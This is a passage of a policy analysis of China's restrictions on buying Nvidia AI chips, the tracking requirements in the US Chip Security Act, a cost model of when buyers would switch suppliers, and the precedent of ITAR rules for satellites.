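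The CAC had not announced a comparable decision against Nvidia. The October report carried by Air Freight News, *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban, sources say*, adds that Chinese authorities had taken no regulatory action over the security accusations against Nvidia. But the informal notices reached ByteDance and Alibaba, which matter much more to an AI chip company than government offices do. The authorities could also withdraw or relax the notices without reversing a published ruling.

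WilmerHale argued in 2023 that Micron was an easy target because China could buy memory elsewhere, and that Beijing was less likely to retaliate against American chipmakers that were harder to replace. Nvidia was much harder to replace, which may be why the authorities at first advised against using the H20 mainly for sensitive purposes.

### Security, bargaining or industrial policy?

Chinese officials could have been sincerely worried about security even without evidence of a backdoor. American lawmakers were proposing to track chips, and buyers could not quickly inspect the ones Nvidia sold them. If Congress required it, Nvidia could also use software updates to add new functions to chips that had no backdoor when sold. The officials' focus on government work fits this explanation, since China had restricted Tesla cars and iPhones at sensitive sites for similar reasons. But security alone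 does not explain why officials asked companies to justify choosing Nvidia over Chinese suppliers.

Others saw the summons as a move in trade negotiations. Chen (2025) noted in *For Nvidia* that it came days after American and Chinese officials met in Stockholm. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, quoted by The Decoder, said that China could now do without Nvidia's chips and could easily use them to bargain. Charlie Chai of 86Research thought that China still needed them and that the warning was mostly symbolic. There is a precedent for bargaining over such measures, since American officials took up the ban on Micron with Beijing. But the evidence that the summons was a bargaining move is mainly its timing, which the AI Action Plan, published the week before, could also explain.

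There is better evidence that the authorities wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. In September 2024 they had urged companies to choose domestic chips over the H20, and they had also introduced energy standards that the H20 didn't meet. Investors also expected Chinese chipmakers to benefit. Shares in Cambricon rose by their 20% daily limit when news of the August notices broke. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thought Beijing was using uncertainty about regulation to ensure that Huawei could sell all the chips it could make, while letting companies buy H20s to meet the remaining demand. This would explain why the first notices discouraged purchases without banning them.

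Lutnick's remark strengthened the case for self-reliance. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials found it "insulting" and looked for ways to stop companies buying the H20. The word "addicted" was especially provocative in a country that fought two wars with Britain over the opium trade. Lutnick had also described the policy Chinese planners most wanted to avoid, in which the United States sells China just enough chips to keep it dependent.

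Bloomberg's sources said officials were worried about tracking and wanted to promote domestic chips. But the effort to move companies away from the H20 began at least eight months before the Chip Security Act reached Congress, so the Act's proposal to track chips cannot have started it. The proposal gave Chinese regulators a public argument for a policy they already had, and they could use it before any chip contained the tracking feature.

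## Did fear of tracking or state policy move Chinese buyers away from Nvidia?

Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia chips after regulators raised concerns about tracking in July 2025, but they could not get many. American and Chinese officials limited supply at different times, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China. The order of events helps distinguish four plausible explanations for Nvidia's decline in China: American export restrictions, Chinese industrial policy, fear of tracking, and better Chinese chips.

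### The order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia launched the RTX Pro 6000D in mid-2025 as another weakened product for China. Many Chinese companies thought it too expensive for its performance, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026). *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) adds that they hoped Washington would soon allow something better.

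In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that several companies had expected to order tens of thousands of the cards and had begun testing them. The CAC, the internet regulator behind the July summons, then told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop. This went further than its August instruction to pause H20 orders.

The newspaper also reported that regulators had asked Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with the chips Nvidia could sell in China, and had concluded that the Chinese chips were as good or better. Officials could use that comparison to judge whether companies would manage without Nvidia's chips, but not to determine whether those chips contained a backdoor.

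In November 2025 Reuters reported a broader rule requiring new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on those further along. A nearly finished data centre is as exposed to a backdoor as one just begun, but replacing its chips costs more.

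### American permission and Chinese limits

In December 2025 President Trump cleared the sale of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS began case-by-case reviews the next month. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them, before going to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Those with licences could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips each. If that limit applied to all ten, they could buy up to a million chips in total, half of what Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered by January. American policy therefore still limited sales after the ban ended.

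Few chips arrived at first. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). According to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), the main obstacle by then was that Beijing had deliberately restricted purchases.

Chinese officials relaxed these limits slightly that month. They told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy some H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The permission covered training models, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, the work of running finished models. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Analysts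 quoted by Feng saw this as temporary relief for companies training advanced models while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

The first approved deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, but said they could send more to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. That option was of limited use because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

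Nvidia could not predict what Beijing would let in. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late August the company forecast no data centre revenue from China, even though it had begun shipping chips there. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

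On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and Nvidia's sales to China were under closer scrutiny, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. BIS had issued its rule on overseas data centres with Chinese clients the day before the announcement. Any of these, or Beijing's import limits, could have contributed to the halt, so it is weak evidence for any of the four explanations.

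### Did companies still want Nvidia chips?

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered the mainland through intermediaries. But Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion, each would have cost only $4,000. At an assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, closer to the number the internet companies reportedly received. Earlier sales cannot explain the difference, because Nvidia had shipped very few H200s to China before that quarter. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

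On either reading, licensed sales were small. They were about half the $4.6 billion that Nvidia earned from the H20 in the quarter before the April 2025 restriction. They were also less than 3% of the company's worldwide data centre revenue for the previous quarter, which was $89 billion (Global News, *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*). Eighty thousand H200s would provide about 9% as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production. Companies were not free to import the chips, so low sales are not good evidence of weak demand.

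Prices in the unofficial market point to strong demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow in China.

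These are asking prices, and they can rise because supply shrinks as well as because demand grows. The memory shortage has also made servers in general more expensive. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* provides firmer evidence, citing a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That is about 1.7 times what Huawei was quoting for an Ascend 950DT in September, and the H200 is nearly twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic.

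The largest orders were for a weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500. The card is designed for professional desktop computers, but it is among the strongest Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can still buy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, for a total of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). In total, Chinese customers ordered more than 6 million of the cards.

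The companies will get far fewer cards than that. Nvidia reportedly told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, and indicated that it could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. About 1% of the orders should arrive by early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to give much of its capacity at TSMC to its Rubin chips instead. Neither government's restrictions would directly cause this shortage.

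The orders probably exaggerate what Chinese companies need. Six million cards is more than all the AI chips that reached the Chinese market in 2025. A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times as many cards as it wants. If every customer did this, orders for 6 million would represent a real need for 600,000. Even that would be substantial, and 권 reports that at least one buyer, a company listed in Shenzhen, has disclosed an agreement to buy 20,000 of the cards, worth about $228 million at the reported price. The company warned investors that it might receive fewer or wait longer.

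The RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which had attracted little interest the year before. Nvidia has since stopped making the older card, and its price in China has doubled. Stan reports that companies changed their minds as computing power stayed scarce and they lost hope that Washington would allow better chips. They had heard the official warnings about backdoors well before they placed these orders.

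Chinese companies also used Nvidia chips abroad. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new BIS rule on overseas data centres to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By comparison, licensed sales of $2.4 billion a quarter would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. The forecast may include revenue lost from customers who leave Nvidia to avoid the new rule, so it is only a rough guide to Chinese demand.

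### Testing the four explanations

Each explanation predicts a different combination of behaviour by companies and officials.

| Explanation | What Chinese companies would do | What Chinese officials would do |
|---|---|---|
| American denial | Buy as many Nvidia chips as Washington allows | Let those chips in |
| Chinese industrial policy | Keep trying to buy Nvidia chips | Restrict them where Chinese chips can do the work, and relax where they cannot |
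| Distrust of tracking | Avoid Nvidia chips or pay less for them, even when both governments allow sales | Restrict them most in sensitive work, however good Chinese chips are |
| Better Chinese chips | Switch by choice, at least for some work | Have little need to restrict Nvidia |

#### American denial

American rules bar Chinese companies from buying Blackwell chips. They also delayed H200 sales until at least the spring of 2026, while American officials decided who could buy the chips and on what terms. After that, hundreds of thousands of H200s stayed in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let most of them in, even though ten companies had American permission to buy them.

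American policy also made companies more willing to order the RTX Pro 5500 by keeping better chips out of reach. It gave Chinese officials a reason to build an industry that Washington could not cut off, so some Chinese industrial policy is itself a response to American restrictions.

#### Industrial policy

Chinese industrial policy fits more of the events than the other explanations do. Officials compared Chinese chips with Nvidia's before they stopped purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D. They also reserved state-funded data centres for Chinese suppliers and asked companies to justify each exception. The reported reason for keeping H200s outside the mainland was to support domestic chipmakers. Meanwhile, companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips.

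In guidance from July 2026, officials allowed some H200s for training, which Chinese chips still do badly, and favoured domestic chips for inference, which they do better. If officials had believed the H200 contained a backdoor, they would have had little reason to let leading developers train their most valuable models on it.

Security could still justify treating the two kinds of work differently, because inference handles users' questions, which may contain private information, and a remote shutdown would interrupt services that people rely on. But officials reportedly asked companies why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. That question is about performance and supply, since an H200 would be no safer if the Chinese chips were inadequate.

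One weakness of the simplest industrial policy explanation, that Beijing wants to protect Huawei's sales, is that Huawei was already selling every AI chip it could make. The H200s in Hong Kong would therefore have taken few sales from it in 2026. In 2025, Lennart Heim of RAND suggested that Beijing would let companies use Nvidia chips to meet the demand Huawei could not. Chinese officials have since been stricter than he suggested.

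If Beijing wants developers to move to Chinese chips in the long term, that would explain the difference. A developer with plenty of Nvidia chips has little reason to help Huawei improve its software, and may stay with Nvidia even when Huawei can supply enough. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Chinese officials could also have held back Nvidia's chips as a bargaining tool, since the US had allowed their sale after trade negotiations.

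This policy leaves Chinese AI developers with fewer chips than they could otherwise buy. Beijing's decision to allow some H200s suggests that officials recognised this drawback, at least for training.

#### Distrust of tracking

Distrust of tracking does not explain well what Chinese companies did. They ordered millions of Nvidia cards, bought H200s when officials let them, and rented Nvidia chips abroad. Renting abroad does not protect a company from tracking, and it can put the company's work in places where the United States has more influence. Some buyers also used the unofficial market, where an intermediary could tamper with a chip before delivery.

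If buyers were worried about backdoors, they might also have paid less for Nvidia chips than their performance would justify. The university's H200s cost about 1.7 times as much as Huawei's 950DT for nearly twice the arithmetic speed, so any such discount appears small. But this is only one purchase, and Nvidia's better software makes its chips more valuable, which could hide a larger discount.

Owners of smuggled chips have the most to fear from a location check. American officials expect a licensed H200 in Beijing to be there, but a Blackwell server there is evidence of a violation. Even so, sellers were asking more than three times as much for Blackwell servers as for H200 servers. If a B300 is a fair guide to the chips inside, the Blackwell servers are a little over twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Buyers may have wanted Blackwell's faster 4-bit mode, or they may have expected no one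 to check. There is no sign that the risk of detection made these chips cheap.

Distrust fits the behaviour of officials somewhat better. Their first notices about the H20, in August 2025, were strictest for government and national security work. The rule for state-funded data centres may also have protected some sensitive systems. But it covered projects based on their funding rather than the data they handled, and it allowed exceptions for those further along. By 2026, the reported limits on the H200 depended more on the kind of computing than on how sensitive the work was.

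#### Better Chinese chips

Better Chinese chips made it easier for officials to restrict Nvidia's weaker products. In 2025, regulators reportedly believed that Chinese chips already matched the chips Nvidia could sell in China. Companies' lack of interest in Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D that year is weak evidence that Chinese chips had caught up. The reported reasons were the card's price and the hope of getting a better Nvidia chip, and companies rushed to order a similar card once that hope faded.

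The RTX Pro 5500 orders are a more serious problem for this explanation because the companies want the cards mainly for inference, where Chinese chips are strongest. If they could get enough good Chinese chips, they would have less reason to spend billions on a desktop card from Nvidia. They may be ordering it because they prefer Nvidia's software, or because they will accept any chip they can find. The long queues for Huawei's chips suggest that the shortage matters a lot, so the orders do not prove that companies consider Chinese chips inadequate.

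Unlike the H20, the H200 has some abilities that Chinese alternatives have yet to match. Companies want it for training, particularly in combination with Nvidia's software. Improvement in Chinese chips therefore helps to explain why officials could restrict the H20 in 2025 but had to make some exceptions for the H200 a year later. It does not explain why companies would have given up the H200 by choice, and most apparently did not.

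### Why tracking and industrial policy are hard to separate

Chinese officials may want a domestic chip industry partly because they fear that the United States could track Nvidia's chips or cut off supplies, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. Either fear would be a good reason to support Huawei, reserve state-funded data centres for Chinese chips and limit imports of the H200, so it is impossible to tell from these policies alone which fear mattered more.

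Chinese officials may also have used tracking as a convenient justification for a policy they wanted for other reasons, since they were steering companies away from the H20 before Congress considered the Chip Security Act. They could still have believed that tracking was a risk. Without records of their discussions, it is difficult to tell how much the American proposals strengthened the existing policy.

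The behaviour of companies is easier to interpret, since they tried to buy Nvidia chips at considerable expense and despite official discouragement. But they were reacting to an accusation that regulators had not proved. No American law required location verification in the H200, the RTX Pro 6000D or the RTX Pro 5500 when companies ordered them, so none of these episodes tested how buyers respond to a mandated feature. The episodes show that suspicion of tracking did not deter many buyers during a severe shortage. Buyers might respond differently to a chip they knew would report its location to a foreign government, especially if they could get a good Chinese chip without a long wait.

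## When would a mandated feature make a buyer change supplier?

There is no real mandate to study, but a buyer's decision to change supplier would depend much less on the cost of a location check than on the buyer's fear of what might follow it.

### The buyer's choice

Suppose a company needs a fixed amount of computing power. It can buy a system of covered chips, which contain the mandated feature, or an outside supplier's system that does the same work. It switches to the outside supplier if

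P + F + (q × L) > S + M.

On the left, P is the price of the covered system, F is what the feature costs the buyer, q is the chance that the buyer loses access to the chips or to support for them, and L is the loss if that happens. On the right, S is the cost of the outside system and M is the cost of moving the buyer's software to it. The two systems must do equal work, so S includes any extra chips, networking and electricity that slower chips need.

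The following figures are illustrative. The covered system costs $100 million, the feature $1 million and a cut-off $200 million. The outside system costs $140 million, and moving the software costs $10 million. In millions of dollars, the buyer switches if

100 + 1 + 200q > 140 + 10,

which means that q must exceed 49 ÷ 200, or 24.5%. If the outside system's cost falls to $110 million and the cost of moving to $5 million, the threshold drops to 14 ÷ 200, or 7%. The same American rule that this buyer once tolerated could then drive it away, without any change in the rule.

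The feature's $1 million cost lowers the first threshold by only half a percentage point, from 25% to 24.5%, and $1 million is probably too high. The largest estimate for running landmark servers worldwide was $12.5 million a year. Nvidia makes about 5.9 million AI chips a year, so spread over one year's production, that is about $2 a chip. A $100 million system of B300s, at $40,000 each, has 2,500 chips, so its share would be about $5,000 a year. The buyer would also have staff costs, but these would matter only if they reached tens of millions of dollars.

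Buyers also faced some risk of a cut-off before anyone proposed a feature. In April 2025, the US government stopped sales of the H20 with an ordinary licensing rule. If a buyer already sees a 10% chance of losing access, the feature would have to raise that chance by another 14.5 points to cause a switch in the first case. In the second case, the buyer switches at anything above 7.5%, so it would already have left without the feature. Blaming a location check for a lost customer therefore requires showing that the customer would otherwise have stayed.

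### How checks, switches, bans and shortages change the result

The table changes one part of the example at a time. All the amounts are again illustrative.

| Situation | Change to the first example | Chance of a cut-off above which the buyer switches |
|---|---|---|
| Location check with a remote off-switch | None | 24.5% |
| Location check alone | A cut-off costs $50 million, because the chips keep running | 98% |
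| Official pressure to buy domestic chips | Choosing the covered system costs the buyer an extra $30 million | 9.5% |
| State purchasing ban | The buyer may not choose the covered system | Any, including zero |
| Outside chips 20% dearer | The outside system costs $168 million | 38.5% |
| Long wait for outside chips | Delay costs the buyer $160 million | Never |

If the US government turned against a buyer whose chips had only a location check, the buyer would lose repairs, software updates and future deliveries, but its existing machines would keep working. With an off-switch, the buyer could lose the whole system at once, perhaps while customers were using it. An off-switch can also make a shutdown more likely, since a hacker might trigger it, or an official might do so by mistake. An off-switch therefore gives the buyer a much stronger reason to change supplier than a location check does,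 provided that the buyer believes the seller about which one the chip has.

If a government bans the purchase of a supplier's chips, a buyer's other reasons for choosing them no longer matter. Chinese data centres with state funding must buy Chinese chips whether or not Nvidia's contain a location check. But a foreign government could also impose a ban in response to a mandated feature, and companies would then have to change supplier even if they were willing to accept the feature. This is a realistic possibility, since China's regulators summoned Nvidia over a proposal alone.

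Shortages of Chinese chips make buyers less likely to switch. Buyers of Huawei's best chips were waiting more than a year in 2026, and a company that would lose $160 million from the delay would keep the covered system even if it knew it would be cut off later. This may help explain why Chinese companies ordered so many Nvidia cards despite official warnings. If the shortage ends in 2028, as Bernstein expects, they should become less willing to risk being cut off.

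The cut-off risk at which switching makes sense also depends on what the buyer uses the chips for. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $100 million of Nvidia's B300s offers as much memory bandwidth as $100 million of Huawei's 950DTs. For a buyer that cares only about bandwidth, the threshold is 4.5%, or 34.5% if Huawei's reported 60% price increase comes on top of the assumed price. A buyer that needs raw 4-bit speed would have to spend $340 million on Huawei's chips to match $100 million of B300s, and no risk of a cut-off would justify that in this example. A mandated feature could therefore drive away some Nvidia customers who run finished models but have almost no effect on those who train new ones.

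A cut-off would also cost some buyers more than others. A defence ministry might put the loss at $1 billion, which lowers the threshold in the first example to 4.9%. This is consistent with the first Chinese notices about the H20, which were strictest for government and national security work.

The simple formula leaves out the risks of buying the outside chip. Huawei could run short of memory, or Washington could penalise a foreign company for using Ascend chips. A 5% chance of losing $200 million from such an event adds $10 million to the outside system's expected cost and raises the threshold from 24.5% to 29.5%.

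It also leaves out the next purchase. A buyer that has moved its software to the outside chips would have to pay another $10 million to move back, so it would return to the covered chips only if the chance of a cut-off fell below 14.5%, compared with the 24.5% at which it left. Repealing a badly designed feature may therefore not bring back the buyers it drove away.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

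Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their version that month. Reuters (2025) described the House bill as requiring companies such as Nvidia to include location technology in AI chips before exporting them. Congress has since weakened that requirement.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and compares them with the original. The Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern". It must do so "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques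 feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

The mechanism can be software, firmware (the basic software stored on a device), hardware or a physical measure. The definition also includes periodic audits at the customer's approved site, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, statements by the company, and location signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. An August 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) had called more specifically for a mechanism "that permits location verification".

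The Act might therefore not lead to any mandated feature. If Commerce accepted audits, the chip would be identical to one sold before the law, and the only new requirement for the buyer would be an inspector's visit. Some buyers might prefer that to a permanent signal, but others, such as a government running secret projects, might object more to an American inspector on site than to a timing check.

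The Act directs the Commerce Department to write rules that would bind anyone who ships or transfers the chips, including Nvidia and its American rivals, server makers, distributors and foreign resellers. A Malaysian company would have to comply even when selling covered servers to another Malaysian company, while a data centre in Texas would have to comply only if it sent its chips abroad. In practice, the Act could not force Huawei to comply, because Huawei has no American sales to protect.

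Commerce must also write a rule requiring someone to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first get reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This matters to honest buyers because a faulty connection can prevent confirmation just as smuggling can. A report to BIS could bring an investigation and delay the buyer's next order, though it does not switch the chip off.

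The amended bill is slower and more flexible than the original. The last column of the table assumes that the Act becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Write the reporting rule | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
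| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Require stronger mechanisms | Commerce must act if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may act within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

These dates are deadlines, and Commerce could act sooner. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants it to and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could remove incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive.

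The delay also affects whether buyers switch suppliers. A rule that took effect in 2027 would reach buyers while Huawei's chips were still scarce. A stronger rule in 2030 would take effect when Huawei was a more mature competitor, perhaps after the shortage had ended. The stronger rule would apply to chips when someone exports or transfers them, so a buyer in 2027 could not tell what the next generation would contain. For a buyer who expects to stay with the same supplier for ten years, that uncertainty is part of the risk.

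Congress may pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills, which was the last approval congressional leaders needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, published the next day). The final text had not yet appeared, so it could still differ from the March version.

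The other two bills would limit what China can buy. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools. Negotiators have softened its ban on servicing, so companies such as ASML could ask for American permission to service restricted machines. If all three bills pass, Chinese companies will have no legal Blackwell chip to choose over Huawei's, with or without a location check. The Chip Security Act would then affect buyers' choices far more in other countries than in China.

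When members of Congress moved in July to put the three measures in the defence bill, Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

### Would tracking drive customers away?

The chip industry has argued that tracking is unnecessary, that it may not work, and that it would cost American companies their customers.

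Nvidia has largely abandoned the first claim. In 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

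The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes Nvidia, has focused on whether tracking would work. In July 2025, it and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Transformer reports that they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. In March 2026, the SIA described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

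Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful that the measures were feasible. Bill Foster, the congressman who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had privately called them feasible. He said they never put this in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America. The account is one politician's memory of conversations about his own bill, but it fits what Nvidia has done since, including making its own location tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

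Critics of the original bill pointed out that a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years, while the bill allowed only 180 days. That objection is much weaker if a software update is enough. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the secret key needed for a timing check is already built into the processor. IAPS estimated that the work could take as little as six months, and researchers have demonstrated a check on H100 chips using ordinary servers rented from Google as reference points.

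The trade groups are right that a successful demonstration is weaker evidence about a system covering millions of chips, many of which will change hands or break down. But no one can test such a system at full scale without deploying it, so requiring complete proof in advance would rule out any mandate. The March version's one-year deadline and choice of mechanisms address part of the industry's objection.

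Whether built-in controls would drive customers away is harder to settle. Nvidia warned in August 2025 that such controls would undermine trust in American technology. Transformer sets out a broader version of this argument, in which foreign governments may distrust tracked chips and turn to Huawei, whose chips the tracking could not cover. That would work against the Trump administration's aim of making the world depend on American AI hardware.

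Nvidia's statement was mainly about kill switches and backdoors, which the Act does not require. In the example, a buyer facing only a location check would stay unless a cut-off was nearly certain. Nvidia's argument is stronger if buyers expect the check to lead to stricter controls, and Foster has given them reason to. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting. He later told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require licences for operating advanced chips, with verification before a chip could connect. A buyer who reads both interviews could reasonably see a location check as a first step towards an off-switch.

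Rejecting a mandate for tracking features would not remove suspicions that American chips contain backdoors. Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of having backdoors in its chips when no law required a tracking feature, and they did not withdraw the accusation after Nvidia denied it. A mandate would give them a real feature to point to. It might therefore matter most in countries that have not yet decided whether to trust American chips.

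Supporters of the Act argue that tracking could increase American sales. In a letter asking the administration to begin some of the measures before the bill passed, Senator Cotton's office wrote that "no tool is foolproof" but that better checks would let companies sell with greater peace of mind and "open new markets". They expect officials who can see where chips are to be more willing to approve exports to places with a smuggling problem.

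In the example, a check could lower the chance of a cut-off instead of raising it. Suppose an honest Malaysian cloud company sees a 10% chance that Washington will respond to smuggling by restricting sales to the whole country. If location checks convince officials to target only the smugglers, and the chance falls to 5%, the company saves an expected $10 million for a feature that costs $1 million. This benefit depends on Washington continuing to allow sales to buyers that pass the checks. The March text requires checks on exported chips, but the provisions that Rehman quotes do not guarantee those buyers faster licences or protection from later bans.

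CSET makes a more cautious case for tracking. Its September 2026 report compared several methods by how much a regulator could trust the results, how accurate and secure they were, and how easy they were to repeat. Timing checks did better than other remote location methods, inventory software, video inspections, and inspections that require owners to mail chips to an examiner. Physical inspections were also practical, but they become more expensive as the number of chips grows, so CSET would reserve them for following up leads.

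Some limits of timing checks come from geography. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of mainland China, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in the mainland. But Hong Kong and Shenzhen are only about 30 kilometres apart. A signal moving at the speed of light would make the round trip in 0.2 milliseconds, a difference easily lost among ordinary network delays. Timing checks would thus be of little help in telling whether someone had moved an H200 from a Hong Kong warehouse to the mainland.

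A chip that doesn't respond to a timing check could be in China, but it could also be broken, in storage, or disconnected to protect sensitive work. Only an inspection can determine which. BIS has few people to do inspections, and the leads CSET expects from timing checks are useful only if someone has time to follow them up.

CSET proposes starting with a trial period in which each company chooses its own method. BIS could then require the best one or leave the choice open. CSET also wants a single body to know where every chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent operator, certified by BIS, to run the servers. These arrangements would cost more than the software-only scheme that IAPS priced at under $1 million, but they would still add little to the price of a $100 million system. CSET's doubts about effectiveness therefore seem to matter more to the case for tracking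 than its doubts about cost.

### Evidence from satellites

The best-known example of buyers avoiding American controls comes from the satellite industry. In the late 1990s, American investigators concluded that two US companies had given China technical help after failed rocket launches. Congress responded by placing commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for arms exports, effective March 1999. Under ITAR, a single controlled American part could let the US government block the export of a satellite built in Europe.

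The French-led manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space designed satellites without export-controlled American parts and marketed them as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets could launch these satellites without American permission, and launched Apstar 6 in 2005 and Chinasat 6B in 2007.

Over the same period, American manufacturers' share of the world's commercial satellite exports fell from about 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, according to the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group. Industry groups blamed ITAR for much of the decline, and these figures became a standard argument against strict export controls.

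It is hard to attribute the whole fall to the rules, because the comparison begins four years before the law changed. The collapse of the telecoms boom around 2001 also cut demand for satellites, while European manufacturers were improving and had government support. Customers ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so one contract could move a country's share by five percentage points. Other counts, based on different years and types of sale, show a smaller decline.

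BIS tried to measure the losses more directly by surveying the American space industry. In its 2014 report, companies estimated that export controls had cost them between about $1 billion and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. Many of those companies wanted looser rules, but the survey is still better evidence than the market shares because BIS asked about particular lost opportunities. It suggests that ITAR drove some customers away, but on a smaller scale than the fall from 73% to 25% implies.

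The substitute, the supposedly ITAR-free satellites, also still relied on American suppliers. In 2013 the State Department penalised Aeroflex, an American electronics company, for exporting controlled parts without the right licences, and some of those parts had ended up in the satellites. Thales Alenia Space blamed its American suppliers for describing the parts wrongly and gave up the product line. American officials could still put pressure on the European manufacturer through its suppliers, as they can on Huawei through companies that sell it memory or chipmaking tools.

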